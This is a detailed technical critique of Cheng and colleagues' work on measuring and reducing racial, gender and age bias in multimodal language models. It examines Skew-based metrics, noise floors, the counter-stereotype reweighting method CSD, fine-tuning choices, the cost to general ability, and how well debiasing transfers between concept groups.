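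Until someone explains these figures, they are better evidence of the direction of the change in bias than of its size. If Cheng and colleagues applied the same procedure before and after training, a lower score probably means more even answers. But we can't interpret a statement such as "bias fell by 40%" without knowing what the scale means.

MinSkew, by contrast, has no lower limit, so a single concept can dominate the average. Suppose nine concepts each have a MinSkew of −0.1. The model gives a tenth concept's label to 600 images, only one of which shows a Latino person, when an even spread would give about 86. That concept's MinSkew is −4.45, which brings the average over all ten to −0.54 and accounts for more than four-fifths of it. If none of the 600 images had shown a Latino person, the average would be negative infinity unless the researchers used some correction, and Cheng and colleagues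 don't describe one.

Percentage changes in Skew are also misleading, because Skew is logarithmic. When MinSkew improves from −2 to −1, the most underrepresented group goes from 14% of its proper share of the images to 37%, even though the change looks like a halving of the bias.

### The noise floor

Even an unbiased model won't give a label to exactly equal numbers of people from every race, any more than 600 rolls of a die will give exactly 100 sixes. If the model labels n images independently and a group's reference share is p, the standard error of that group's Skew is approximately

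√((1 − p) / (n × p))

CMSC has around 600 test images per concept. With seven equally represented races, the standard error of each race's Skew is √(6/600) = 0.1. MaxSkew is the highest of the seven values, which is nearly always above zero, so even an unbiased model would have a MaxSkew of about 0.14 on average.

Averaging over more concepts gives a steadier result but doesn't remove this floor. Chance pushes MaxSkew up for every concept, so the average settles at 0.14 rather than zero.

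The floor is higher for labels that the model rarely uses. If an unbiased model calls only 60 people "unpleasant", the standard error for each race is 0.32 and the average MaxSkew is about 0.38. If fine-tuning made the model use the word for 600 people but left it unbiased, the average MaxSkew would fall to about 0.14, a reduction of about 60%.

These figures assume that the model labels each image independently, but it will tend to give all seven racial versions of a CMSC scene the same label. This spreads each label more evenly across races, which lowers the floor for race but raises it for gender and age. If the 600 images come from about 86 scenes and the model gives every version of a scene the same label, the standard error for gender is 0.11 instead of 0.04.

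Cheng and colleagues report one value per model and test, without error bars. Large changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few hundredths between two training methods could well be.

Noise is a bigger problem in Howard and colleagues' search results, because each MaxSkew is computed from only 12 images. If a model drew 12 images at random from 12 equally common groups, some groups would appear two, three or four times and others not at all. The average MaxSkew would be about 1.02, which is also what untreated CLIP scored on race and gender.

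This doesn't show that CLIP is unbiased. Because the images come in matched sets, a model that ranked images only by scene would put all 12 versions of the best-matching scene at the top, and its MaxSkew would be zero. The right baseline for an unbiased model is therefore between 0 and 1.02, depending on how strongly it sorts by scene. A fall below 1.02 can be a real improvement, since counterfactual training is meant to teach the model to sort by scene and not by person.

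One way to separate bias from chance is to check whether the same groups rank highest across many occupations. If the draws were random, the highest-ranking groups would vary from one occupation to the next.

The number of groups affects both the highest possible MaxSkew and the score expected by chance. In a preliminary experiment, Howard and colleagues combined race, gender and physical characteristics into 60 groups. CLIP's MaxSkew over the top 60 images was 0.69, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 when they grouped the same images by only two attributes at a time. They interpreted the higher score as a sign of even greater bias. But drawing 60 images at random would give an average MaxSkew of about 0.57 with 12 groups and 1.34 with 60, so the score would be expected to rise with finer groups even if bias did not.

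More recent work often uses far more images per query. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) uses the top 1,000 results on FairFace. With that many results, chance alone would produce a MaxSkew of only about 0.025 for two equally common genders.

Researchers can also estimate the floor directly by shuffling the group labels among the images many times, recalculating MaxSkew each time, and averaging the results. They can then compare the real score with that average. For matched images, they should shuffle the labels within each set to preserve the effect of the scene.

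### One score for several attributes

Cheng and colleagues take the highest Skew across race, gender and age together, which gives race the most influence because its Skew can reach the highest value. Suppose a model gives the label "nurse" only to women, the greatest gender bias possible, and 30% of those women are East Asian. The Skew is 0.69 for women and ln(0.30 / 0.143) = 0.74 for East Asian people, so MaxSkew is the race figure. Training could then remove the gender bias completely without changing MaxSkew. MinSkew would show that men are missing in this case, but in a less extreme one it could hide gender bias in the same way.

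A score over combined groups can also hide changes. Howard and colleagues trained three contrastive models on images that vary in race and gender, and MaxSkew over the 12 combinations fell in all three. They also calculated Bias@K, which is positive when the top results contain more men than women, negative when they contain more women, and zero when the numbers are equal.

| Model | Bias@K before training | Bias@K after training |
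|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| ALIP | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| FLAVA | −0.05 | 0.10 |

CLIP went from favouring women to favouring men by a somewhat smaller margin. In ALIP and FLAVA, the gender imbalance grew. The test covered only about 32 occupations with 12 images each, so the small change in ALIP could be chance. But all three models moved towards favouring men, a shift that MaxSkew cannot show. Reporting each attribute separately, alongside the combined score, would avoid this problem.

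### The wording of the question

A bias score for a multimodal language model also depends on what the researcher asks. Cheng and colleagues begin their question with "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face", then ask whether the person is one of the listed concepts and tell the model to respond with one of them.

This is an odd way to test whether a model relies on race, gender and age, because the question instructs the model to use them. A model that normally judges by clothes and surroundings might judge by the face only because of that instruction, so its score would partly measure how well it follows instructions. Fine-tuning could then lower the score by teaching the model to ignore that one instruction, with little effect on how it answers ordinary questions.

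One argument for the wording is that it makes the test demanding. A model that gives even answers when invited to stereotype would probably do at least as well on a neutral question. Cheng and colleagues also put the same question to every model, so the comparison before and after training is fair in that respect. But they don't report a second set of results with a neutral wording, such as "Which of these best describes the person?" If bias fell equally under both, the wording would not matter much.

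Evidence from other tests suggests that the kind of question asked could greatly affect the measured bias. Chen and colleagues asked five models three kinds of question about the same face-edited photographs: a choice between two options, a multiple-choice question about social and economic status, and a request for a salary figure. The differences between demographic groups varied substantially with the kind of question.

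### The list of answer options

The list of options differs between concept groups, and it affects the average score even if the model's underlying preference stays the same.

Suppose a model labels 100 male and 100 female faces as either "nurse" or "doctor". It labels 30 men and 90 women as nurses, and the other 70 men and 10 women as doctors. MaxSkew is 0.41 for "nurse" and 0.56 for "doctor", an average of 0.48. The researcher then adds "teacher" as a third option, and the model chooses it for half the people in each of those four groups. "Teacher" has a Skew of zero and the other two scores don't change, so the average drops by a third, to 0.32, even though the gender split among the remaining nurses and doctors is the same as before.

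A score on personality is therefore not directly comparable with a score on education. Comparing the same model on the same list before and after training avoids most of this problem.

Forcing a single answer also discards the probabilities behind it. If the only options were "nurse" and "doctor", and a model gave "nurse" a probability of 51% for every woman and 49% for every man, it would label every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. Skew would be at its maximum because of a difference of two percentage points. If the probabilities were 90% for women and 60% for men, the model would label everyone a nurse, and the Skew for "nurse" would be zero despite a difference of 30 percentage points. A small amount of training could therefore reduce Skew sharply, or a large change in the model could leave it unchanged.

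Comparing probabilities, as Xiao and colleagues did, avoids this. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) asks questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?", offers "Yes", "No" and "Unsure", and measures how much the probability of "Yes" differs between images of women and men. The "Unsure" option lets a model decline to guess from a face. Declining is often right, but frequent refusals can hide bias, as Hirota and colleagues found.

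### Different formulas with the same name

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes MaxSkew as a popular measure of bias in image search and lists six recent papers that use it. But researchers don't all mean the same thing by MaxSkew.

*From Global to Local* (2025) uses the usual formula and averages it over several text descriptions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the largest absolute Skew over the top 100 images. If a search returned 75 women and 25 men from a balanced collection, the usual MaxSkew would be 0.41 and this version would be 0.69. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) defines "Max Skew" as the relative difference between two groups' average similarity to a caption, averaged over all pairs of groups. If the averages were 0.25 for men and 0.24 for women, the score would be about 0.04. Because this score doesn't count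 images, it doesn't show whether the search results would be balanced.

MaxSkew gives the first result and the hundredth equal weight, although people searching for a picture mostly look at the first few. Some researchers add a measure called NDKL, which takes rank into account. It compares the mix of groups with the desired mix in the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, and gives more weight to the top of the list. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Howard and colleagues trained FLAVA on images varying in physical characteristics and gender, its MaxSkew fell from 0.92 to 0.81, but its NDKL rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40.

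## Fine-tuning on counterfactual images: equal weights or counter-stereotype weights

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four multimodal language models on CMSC using two methods. *Plain fine-tuning* weights every image equally. *Counter-stereotype debiasing* (CSD) uses skew to give more weight to images of groups that the model underrepresents for a concept, such as male nurses. On held-out CMSC images, CSD reduced bias more than plain fine-tuning in all four models. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the extra weight on underrepresented groups and how much from larger training steps.

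### Plain fine-tuning step by step

A training example has an image, a question and the correct answer. For a picture of a male nurse, the question might be "What is this person's occupation?" and the answer "nurse". The training program then does the following:

1. It passes the picture through the image encoder and the connecting module to the language model, along with the question.
2. It has the language model compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
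3. It calculates the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
4. It works out how each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) affects the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

For a correct answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is the sum over all T tokens of

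−ln P(y_t | image, question, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The model generates one token at a time, so each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the correct answer. Training usually averages the loss over a small batch of examples before updating the parameters.

Suppose "nurse" is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 90% for a picture of a woman in scrubs but 20% for the matching picture of a man. The losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Each picture pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the token's probability. This is 0.1 for the woman and 0.8 for the man, so his picture pushes eight times as hard as hers, even though both losses have equal weight in the average.

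Plain fine-tuning uses a loss with no term for race, gender or age, so it can reduce bias only by making the model better at labelling a balanced set of images.

### The argument for unequal weights

Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a balanced dataset with equal weights is not enough. Such a dataset contains as many male nurses as female ones, whichever group the model neglects, so the neglected group gets no extra weight. They argue that training has to counteract the model's existing bias, much as neutralising an acid takes an alkali rather than water. A deliberately unbalanced dataset wouldn't solve the problem, because different models have different biases. They instead keep the balanced dataset and reweight its images for each model.

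The argument is somewhat overstated, since the neglected picture in the example above already has the larger loss. A model able to label every training image correctly would also reach almost no loss under either scheme if training were unlimited. But developers stop long before that point and use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. Many errors remain when training ends, so it matters which ones training corrects first.

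### How CSD scores, samples and weights images

CSD first calculates the Skew of every attribute-concept pair from the model's answers. Each image in CMSC shows a person with a race, a gender and an age, so three Skew values apply to it, and its score is the one furthest from zero. For example, if the values for a picture of a young white female nurse are −0.05 for young, 0.10 for white and 0.41 for female, its score is 0.41.

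Before each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program builds a new training set. It goes through the images one at a time and uses each image's score, s, and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- **If s is above zero**, the program draws a random number between 0 and s + τ₁ and keeps the image only if the number is greater than s. The probability of keeping it is τ₁ / (s + τ₁).
- **If s is zero or below**, the program always keeps the image. It also adds the size of s, ignoring the minus sign, to a running total for the attribute-concept pair that produced the score. When the total exceeds τ₂, the program adds a second copy of the current image and resets the total to zero.

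During training, the program also multiplies each image's loss by exp(−s). For N images, it minimises

(1/N) × Σ exp(−s_i) × L_i

where s_i is the score of image i and L_i is its ordinary loss. Cheng and colleagues call this the Social Fairness Loss.

With both thresholds set to 1, the program keeps an image scoring 0.5 with probability 1/1.5 = 0.67 and multiplies its loss by 0.61. It always keeps an image scoring −0.5 and multiplies its loss by 1.65. The running total for images scoring −0.5 goes from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.5, passing the threshold at the third image, so about one in three gets a second copy.

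| Image's score | Average copies per epoch | Loss weight | Copies × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| −2 | 2 | 7.39 | 14.78 |

The last column shows how much an image counts compared with plain fine-tuning. An image with a score of −0.5 counts more than five times as much as one with a score of 0.5. Each image can have at most two copies, so for strongly neglected groups most of the extra emphasis comes from the loss weight.

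The exponential, exp(−Skew), is a group's proper share of the labels divided by its actual share. In the earlier example, where the model labelled 30 male and 90 female nurses correctly, men get a weight of 2 and women a weight of 2/3, so each group has a weighted count of 60.

Loss weighting alone therefore offsets the imbalance in the labels, and resampling gives men's pictures still more weight. Each man's picture appears 1.5 times on average and each woman's 0.71 times. With both methods, a man's picture counts 6.3 times as much as a woman's, although the model gave the label to only three times as many women as men. If the program updates the scores as the model changes, this difference shrinks as the groups approach parity, and CSD becomes plain fine-tuning when Skew reaches zero. If the program calculates the scores only once, training could overshoot and favour men.

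A more serious weakness is that CSD reduces three biases to one score. Suppose a model overuses "nurse" for women (0.41) and underuses it for Latino people (−0.60). A picture of a Latina nurse gets a score of −0.60, so its loss counts 1.82 times as much as usual. That helps correct the race bias, but it also gives extra weight to a picture of a female nurse, a stereotype the model already has. Race will often determine the score, just as it often determines MaxSkew.

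The formula also fails if the model never gives a concept's label to some group, because Skew is then minus infinity and the loss weight becomes infinite.

### What resampling and loss weighting each contribute

Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts of CSD separately by training each model with resampling alone and with loss weighting alone. The table shows MinSkew and MaxSkew on CMSC, and all training also used CMSC.

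| Model | Untreated | Plain fine-tuning | Resampling only | Loss weighting only | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −1.62 / 1.48 | −0.71 / 0.81 | −0.70 / 0.77 | −0.54 / 0.58 | −0.49 / 0.56 |
| LLaVA-13B | −1.67 / 0.54 | −1.51 / 0.46 | −1.04 / 0.43 | −1.04 / 0.44 | −0.82 / 0.42 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.51 / 1.10 | −0.82 / 1.02 | −0.74 / 0.78 | −0.64 / 0.80 | −0.62 / 0.72 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.58 / 1.42 | −0.82 / 0.90 | −0.81 / 0.40 | −0.79 / 0.42 | −0.77 / 0.16 |

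Each part alone gave better scores than plain fine-tuning in every model, and the combination was best throughout. The paper's text gives Qwen-VL's MinSkew with resampling alone as −0.62, but that is the figure for full CSD, and the correct figure is −0.74.

In LLaVA-7B, loss weighting accounts for nearly all the gain over plain fine-tuning, and the changes from resampling alone are small enough to be due to chance. In LLaVA-13B, loss weighting and resampling each improve MinSkew by about 0.47 alone and by 0.69 together. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, which makes sense because both methods emphasise the same images.

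Bunny has the lowest MaxSkew after CSD, at 0.16, which is close to what chance alone might produce, but its MinSkew is still −0.77. This could happen if one race is missing about half its share of a label and the other six each gain a little, or if the model almost entirely leaves out some group for a few concepts. Either way, it would be wrong to call Bunny nearly unbiased based on its MaxSkew.

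CSD's advantage may also come partly from larger updates. The formula divides by the number of images rather than the sum of their weights, so the average weight can exceed 1. For example, scores of −1.62 and 1.48, the averages for untreated LLaVA-7B, give weights of 5.0 and 0.23. If half the images had the first score and half had the second, the average weight would be 2.6. With the simplest training algorithm, that is like multiplying the learning rate by 2.6 on average, and a higher learning rate can lower Skew by itself. Other common algorithms, such as Adam, largely cancel a uniform change in the size of the loss. Cheng and colleagues don't say which algorithm they used.

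The resampling results suggest that this is not the full explanation, because resampling kept the loss weights at 1 and still cut Bunny's MaxSkew from 0.90 to 0.40. A better test would tune the learning rate separately for plain fine-tuning and CSD, then compare the resulting models' bias at the same level of general ability.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training, which they adapted from POPE, a paper on *hallucination* (models describing things that aren't in the picture). On CMSC, it lowered LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew to 1.12 but worsened its MinSkew from −1.62 to −2.54. Both scores worsened for the other three models.

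### Training only part of the model

Fine-tuning all the parameters of a multi-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, so developers often train only some of them. Cheng and colleagues compared several options on LLaVA-7B.

| What the training changed | MaxSkew on CMSC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untreated) | 1.48 |
| Vision part only | 1.00 |
| A small LoRA add-on | 0.99 |
| Language part only | 0.98 |
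| All parameters, plain fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| All parameters, CSD | 0.56 |

They trained the whole model because bias can come from the vision part, the language part or the interaction between them. Training both parts lowered MaxSkew by 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the language part alone and 0.48 for the vision part alone. This supports their choice but doesn't show where the bias comes from. If training each part had removed a separate source of bias, training both should have lowered MaxSkew by about 0.98. Apparently, each part can make up for some of the bias in the other. For instance, if the vision part represents uniforms more clearly, the language part relies less on gender.

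LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two much thinner matrices. A typical W in a model of LLaVA-7B's size has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. The number 16 is the *rank* of the correction, and a higher rank lets LoRA make more complicated changes.

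Cheng and colleagues compare LoRA's 0.99 with CSD's 0.56 and conclude that LoRA is less effective. If they trained LoRA with equal weights, though, the proper comparison is with plain fine-tuning, at 0.81. They don't give the rank or learning rate. In Thinking Machines' experiments on text models, *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. If Cheng and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA as for the full model, they may have undertrained it.

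*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) provides more direct evidence on bias. It compared the two methods on five multimodal language models. The researchers showed the models real photographs and asked whether the person had a certain trait or skill, or suited a certain job. The photographs didn't show the answer, so there was no correct concept to train on. The researchers instead used a loss that pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each. They then tested the models on traits, skills and occupations left out of training, and counted those for which a model's average probability of "yes" still differed significantly between men and women.

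| Measure, averaged over five models | Untreated | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits with significant gender bias | 86% | 56% | 38% |
| Skills with significant gender bias | 48% | 22% | 18% |
| Occupations with significant gender bias | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| Score on MMBench, a general benchmark | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

On average, full fine-tuning removed more bias than LoRA but did more damage to general ability. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a better-tuned version of LoRA might have removed more bias. However, both methods increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models before training, and full fine-tuning increased it more. The researchers suggest that the training was too aggressive for a model with little bias to remove.

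### The cost to general ability

General ability fell much less at the learning rates Cheng and colleagues chose. Cheng and colleagues measured it with TextVQA, VQAv2 (questions about pictures) and MMBench (multiple-choice questions). The scores below are percentages, before training and after CSD on CMSC.

| Model | VQAv2 | MMBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 78.50 → 78.16 | 64.69 → 64.20 | 58.21 → 58.39 |
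| LLaVA-13B | 80.00 → 79.75 | 67.70 → 68.30 | 61.30 → 61.42 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.37 → 79.37 | 74.14 → 75.59 | 61.39 → 60.88 |
| Bunny-8B | 82.60 → 82.42 | 76.46 → 76.28 | 65.31 → 65.20 |

Qwen-VL's score fell 0.51 points on TextVQA and rose 1.45 on MMBench, so the paper's figure of under 0.5% for every effect is slightly too low. Still, no model's scores fell much, and CSD lowered scores no more overall than plain fine-tuning, whose largest drop was 0.83 points.

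The low learning rates probably explain much of this. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues give them as 5e-7 (0.0000005) for LLaVA, 1e-6 for Qwen-VL and 1e-7 for Bunny. Raising Bunny's rate fifty-fold, to 5e-6, caused the fall in its TextVQA accuracy described earlier, from 65.20% to 41.06%.

The higher rate did reduce bias more. Bunny's MinSkew on FairFace was −1.14 before training. It rose to −0.86 with the high rate but only to −1.07 with the low rate, about a quarter of the improvement. The −1.07 matches the result for a Bunny model trained with CSD on SocialCounterfactuals, so this comparison probably used that dataset rather than CMSC. The trade-off on CMSC could be better or worse.

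*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. It proves that the most earlier ability a language model can lose in one training step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. Raising the learning rate fifty-fold therefore raises this limit fifty-fold, although the model may lose far less.

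The paper's remedy is to take smaller steps when the loss is high. CSD tends to do the opposite, because neglected images often have high losses and CSD scales those losses up. The benchmark scores suggest this is safe at very low learning rates, but it could make CSD riskier than plain fine-tuning at higher ones.

Developers may be able to reduce this trade-off. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that models forgot much less, even at high learning rates, when fine-tuning also included data similar to their original training data. The model can generate this data itself. Most of the experiments used text models with no more than 46 million parameters, about 150 times smaller than LLaVA-7B, so the result may not hold for debiasing a large multimodal model. It would be worth testing, because if it does hold, developers could raise the learning rate to remove more bias without reducing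 the model's general ability.

The choice of which parameters to train also affects how much general ability a model loses. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in turn, including counting and reading clocks, and measured its general ability on eight other benchmarks. Training the whole language part raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points but lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 23.3. Training only the attention layers raised the new-skill scores by 24.9 points and lowered the general scores by 0.6. Cheng and colleagues warn that debiasing a single part of a model may harm its general abilities, but they give no benchmark scores for the models they partially trained. The results from Zhu, Gong and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on which part is trained.

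Much of what looks like forgetting may be a change in which words the model tends to produce. Zhu and colleagues found that training most of the language part to count made the model more likely to produce numbers when captioning ordinary pictures. Debiasing could have a similar side effect, since training on CMSC repeats the same 18 concept names. A developer could check by having the model caption ordinary pictures before and after training and comparing how often words such as "pleasant" or "career" appear.

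## Training on one concept group and testing on the others

Cheng and colleagues trained four multimodal language models on one of CMSC's three concept groups at a time, then measured bias on all three. Bias fell in almost every test. On average, it fell about 70% as much on the groups left out of training as on the one used. However, each result comes from a single training run, and part of the fall may come from fine-tuning in general rather than the balanced images.

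### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models (LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL-7B and Bunny-8B) separately on the personality, responsibility and education images, once with plain fine-tuning and once with CSD. They tested each of the 24 resulting models on all three sets of images, and each test gave a MinSkew and a MaxSkew. Each method therefore has 72 scores, 24 from intra-subset tests and 48 from cross-subset tests.

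The table shows plain fine-tuning for two of the models. Each cell gives MinSkew, then MaxSkew, and bold marks the intra-subset tests.

| Model and training group | Tested on personality | Tested on responsibility | Tested on education |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, untreated | −0.95 / 2.50 | −0.77 / 2.22 | −0.86 / 3.98 |
| LLaVA-7B, personality | **−0.85 / 1.67** | −0.59 / 2.20 | −0.61 / 3.18 |
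| LLaVA-7B, responsibility | −0.92 / 1.74 | **−0.49 / 1.44** | −0.82 / 2.77 |
| LLaVA-7B, education | −0.98 / 1.78 | −0.69 / 1.57 | **−0.53 / 2.44** |
| Qwen-VL, untreated | −2.47 / 2.58 | −2.53 / 2.27 | −2.82 / 2.41 |
| Qwen-VL, personality | **−0.74 / 1.25** | −1.91 / 0.35 | −2.55 / 2.35 |
| Qwen-VL, responsibility | −0.74 / 1.90 | **−1.32 / 0.12** | −2.80 / 2.39 |
| Qwen-VL, education | −0.84 / 1.68 | −1.88 / 0.22 | **−2.47 / 2.35** |

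Scores are comparable only within a column, and all six untreated MaxSkews are above the formula's ceiling of 1.95.

In LLaVA-7B, the reduction in bias carried over unevenly between concept groups. Training on education images cut MaxSkew on education by 1.55. Training on responsibility images achieved 78% of that reduction, and training on personality images achieved 52%. On responsibility, training on education images cut MaxSkew from 2.22 to 1.57, but training on personality images cut it only to 2.20.

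Qwen-VL's bias after training depended more on the concept group tested than on the group used for training. MaxSkew on responsibility fell from 2.27 to 0.35 or lower whichever images the model trained on. On education, it stayed at 2.35 or higher, even when the model had trained on education images.

### How often bias rose, and how far it fell

Plain fine-tuning left none of the 24 intra-subset scores further from zero than in the untreated model. It did so for 3 of the 48 cross-subset scores, all of them MinSkews:

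- **LLaVA-7B, trained on education and tested on personality:** from −0.949 to −0.976.
- **Bunny, trained on education and tested on responsibility:** from −1.62 to −1.72.
- **Bunny, trained on personality and tested on responsibility:** from −1.6229 to −1.6233, which is effectively no change.

Even the largest of these is small, with the most neglected group going from about 20% of its proper share of a label to about 18%. MaxSkew improved in all three cases, so no combination of training and test group got worse on both scores. With CSD, no score in either kind of test was further from zero than in the untreated model.

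A count of improvements gives small and large ones equal weight, so the next table shows how far the scores moved towards zero on average, combining MinSkew and MaxSkew.

| Model | Plain, trained group | Plain, other groups | CSD, trained group | CSD, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 1.48 |
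| Bunny | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| All four | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Across all four models, the other groups improved 72% as much as the trained group with plain fine-tuning, and 70% as much with CSD. CSD removed more bias, but proportionally no more of the improvement carried over to the other groups. CSD's weakest result was in Bunny, where the other groups improved only about a quarter as much as the trained one.

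These averages are rough because they include the MaxSkews above the ceiling, and because Qwen-VL contributes more than half of the total improvement. A more cautious estimate, using only MinSkew and excluding Qwen-VL, still shows some transfer, though it is small. With plain fine-tuning, MinSkew moved towards zero by an average of 0.18 on the trained concept group and 0.10 on the others. This means the most neglected group's share of a label rose by about a fifth when the model had trained on those concepts, and by about a tenth when it hadn't.

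The differences between models may also reflect their learning rates. If Cheng and colleagues used the rates from the earlier version of their paper, the average improvement under plain fine-tuning rises with the learning rate, from Bunny with the lowest to Qwen-VL with the highest. Qwen-VL also started with the most bias to remove, so the results can't separate the two explanations, and it's unsafe to conclude that Bunny's biases are unusually hard to remove.

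### Training on the tested group is not always best

In the main paper, Cheng and colleagues report that models generally improve most on the concepts they trained on, as one would expect. For example, Qwen-VL's MaxSkew on personality was 1.25 after personality training, 1.90 after responsibility training and 1.68 after education training.

But the main paper reports results only for LLaVA-7B and Qwen-VL. For those two models, plain fine-tuning on the tested group gave the best of the three results on 11 of 12 scores. For the other two models, which appear only in the supplement, it gave the best result on 7 of 12.

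| Model and training group | Tested on personality | Tested on responsibility | Tested on education |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, untreated | −0.73 / 0.68 | −0.74 / 1.82 | −1.16 / 1.63 |
| LLaVA-13B, personality | **−0.66 / 0.56** | −0.40 / 1.39 | −0.99 / 1.47 |
| LLaVA-13B, responsibility | −0.60 / 0.34 | **−0.24 / 1.21** | −1.15 / 1.42 |
| LLaVA-13B, education | −0.64 / 0.43 | −0.27 / 1.37 | **−0.99 / 1.31** |
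| Bunny, untreated | −0.98 / 1.42 | −1.62 / 0.79 | −3.87 / 0.54 |
| Bunny, personality | **−0.96 / 1.11** | −1.62 / 0.77 | −3.86 / 0.49 |
| Bunny, responsibility | −0.91 / 1.03 | **−1.59 / 0.79** | −3.79 / 0.52 |
| Bunny, education | −0.97 / 1.39 | −1.72 / 0.72 | **−3.70 / 0.47** |

The clearest exception is LLaVA-13B tested on personality. Its MaxSkew was 0.56 after personality training but 0.34 after responsibility training. Training on personality images gave the worst result of the three on both scores.

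Five of the six exceptions across all four models involve the personality test, although one is a difference of only 0.0002. The personality group probably has the fewest training images, so models trained on it may have taken fewer training steps. Personality is also hard to show in a picture. A model can learn to judge by the scene more easily from a picture of someone holding a wrench than from a picture of someone being compassionate.

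Responsibility training beat education training on seven of the eight personality scores despite having fewer images, so the number of images doesn't fully explain the differences in results. The overlap between "authority" and "career" images may have helped responsibility training.

These exceptions support the idea that debiasing transfers. If the models had learned only to drop particular links, such as the one between race and "pleasant", then training on wrenches and kitchens would not have reduced bias on personality. Better labelling is also a less convincing explanation here than in an intra-subset test, because a model trained only on responsibility images never learned which pictures Cheng and colleagues call "pleasant" or "belligerent".

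### Where plain fine-tuning failed on its own group

Plain fine-tuning failed most strikingly within the trained group on Qwen-VL. Training on education images lowered the model's education MaxSkew only from 2.41 to 2.35, while CSD lowered it to 0.24 with the same images.

| Qwen-VL tested on education, after training on | Plain fine-tuning | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | −2.55 / 2.35 | −1.51 / 0.54 |
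| Responsibility | −2.80 / 2.39 | −1.58 / 0.67 |
| Education | −2.47 / 2.35 | −0.53 / 0.24 |

The MaxSkews for plain fine-tuning are above the ceiling, but MinSkew doesn't have this problem and shows the same contrast. Before training, the most neglected group typically received about 6% of its proper share of an education label. Plain fine-tuning on education raised that to 8%, and CSD raised it to 59%. Even the CSD models trained on personality or responsibility did much better on education than the plain model trained on education.

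A failed cross-subset test is informative about transfer only if the matching intra-subset test succeeded. Plain training on personality left Qwen-VL's education bias almost unchanged, but plain training on education did hardly any better. The training was too weak to change the model's education answers whichever images it used, so the personality result doesn't show whether debiasing transfers to education.

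CSD's larger training steps may explain part of its advantage here. An image with a MinSkew of −2.82, Qwen-VL's average on education, counts 17 times as much as usual in the loss.

A flaw in CMSC may also contribute. The description for its "university" pictures of older people doesn't mention education, so a model will rarely choose "university" for them. CSD then gives these pictures extra weight and pushes the model towards a label they don't support.

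The results in Bunny fit this explanation well. CSD on education images improved MinSkew on education from −3.87 to −1.84, while CSD on the other two groups only improved it to about −3.75. But in Qwen-VL, CSD on personality images also greatly reduced education bias, so the flawed pictures can't fully explain the results there.

### Whether CSD is always better

Cheng and colleagues write in the supplement that CSD "proves to be the most effective debiasing strategy" in intra-subset, cross-subset and cross-dataset tests. This is nearly right on CMSC, where CSD beat plain fine-tuning on 71 of 72 scores.

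The exception is LLaVA-7B trained and tested on personality, which should be the easiest test. Its MaxSkew was 2.00 with CSD and 1.67 with plain fine-tuning. The 2.00 is the worst result of all six fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-7B on that test, including those that never trained on personality, yet the earlier version of the paper prints it in bold as the better score.

MinSkew improved from −0.85 with plain fine-tuning to −0.67 with CSD, so the result is not a complete failure for CSD. CSD helped the most underrepresented groups more than plain fine-tuning did, but left another group more overrepresented. That can happen when a method adjusts race, gender and age together through a single score per image. A misprint is also possible, although both versions of the paper give the same figure.

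For most combinations, the choice of method made a modest difference. Half of the 71 wins are by less than 0.08, and 27 are by less than 0.05. In one, the scores are 0.1202 and 0.1194. Only seven wins are by more than 1, all on the education test, with six in Qwen-VL and one in Bunny.

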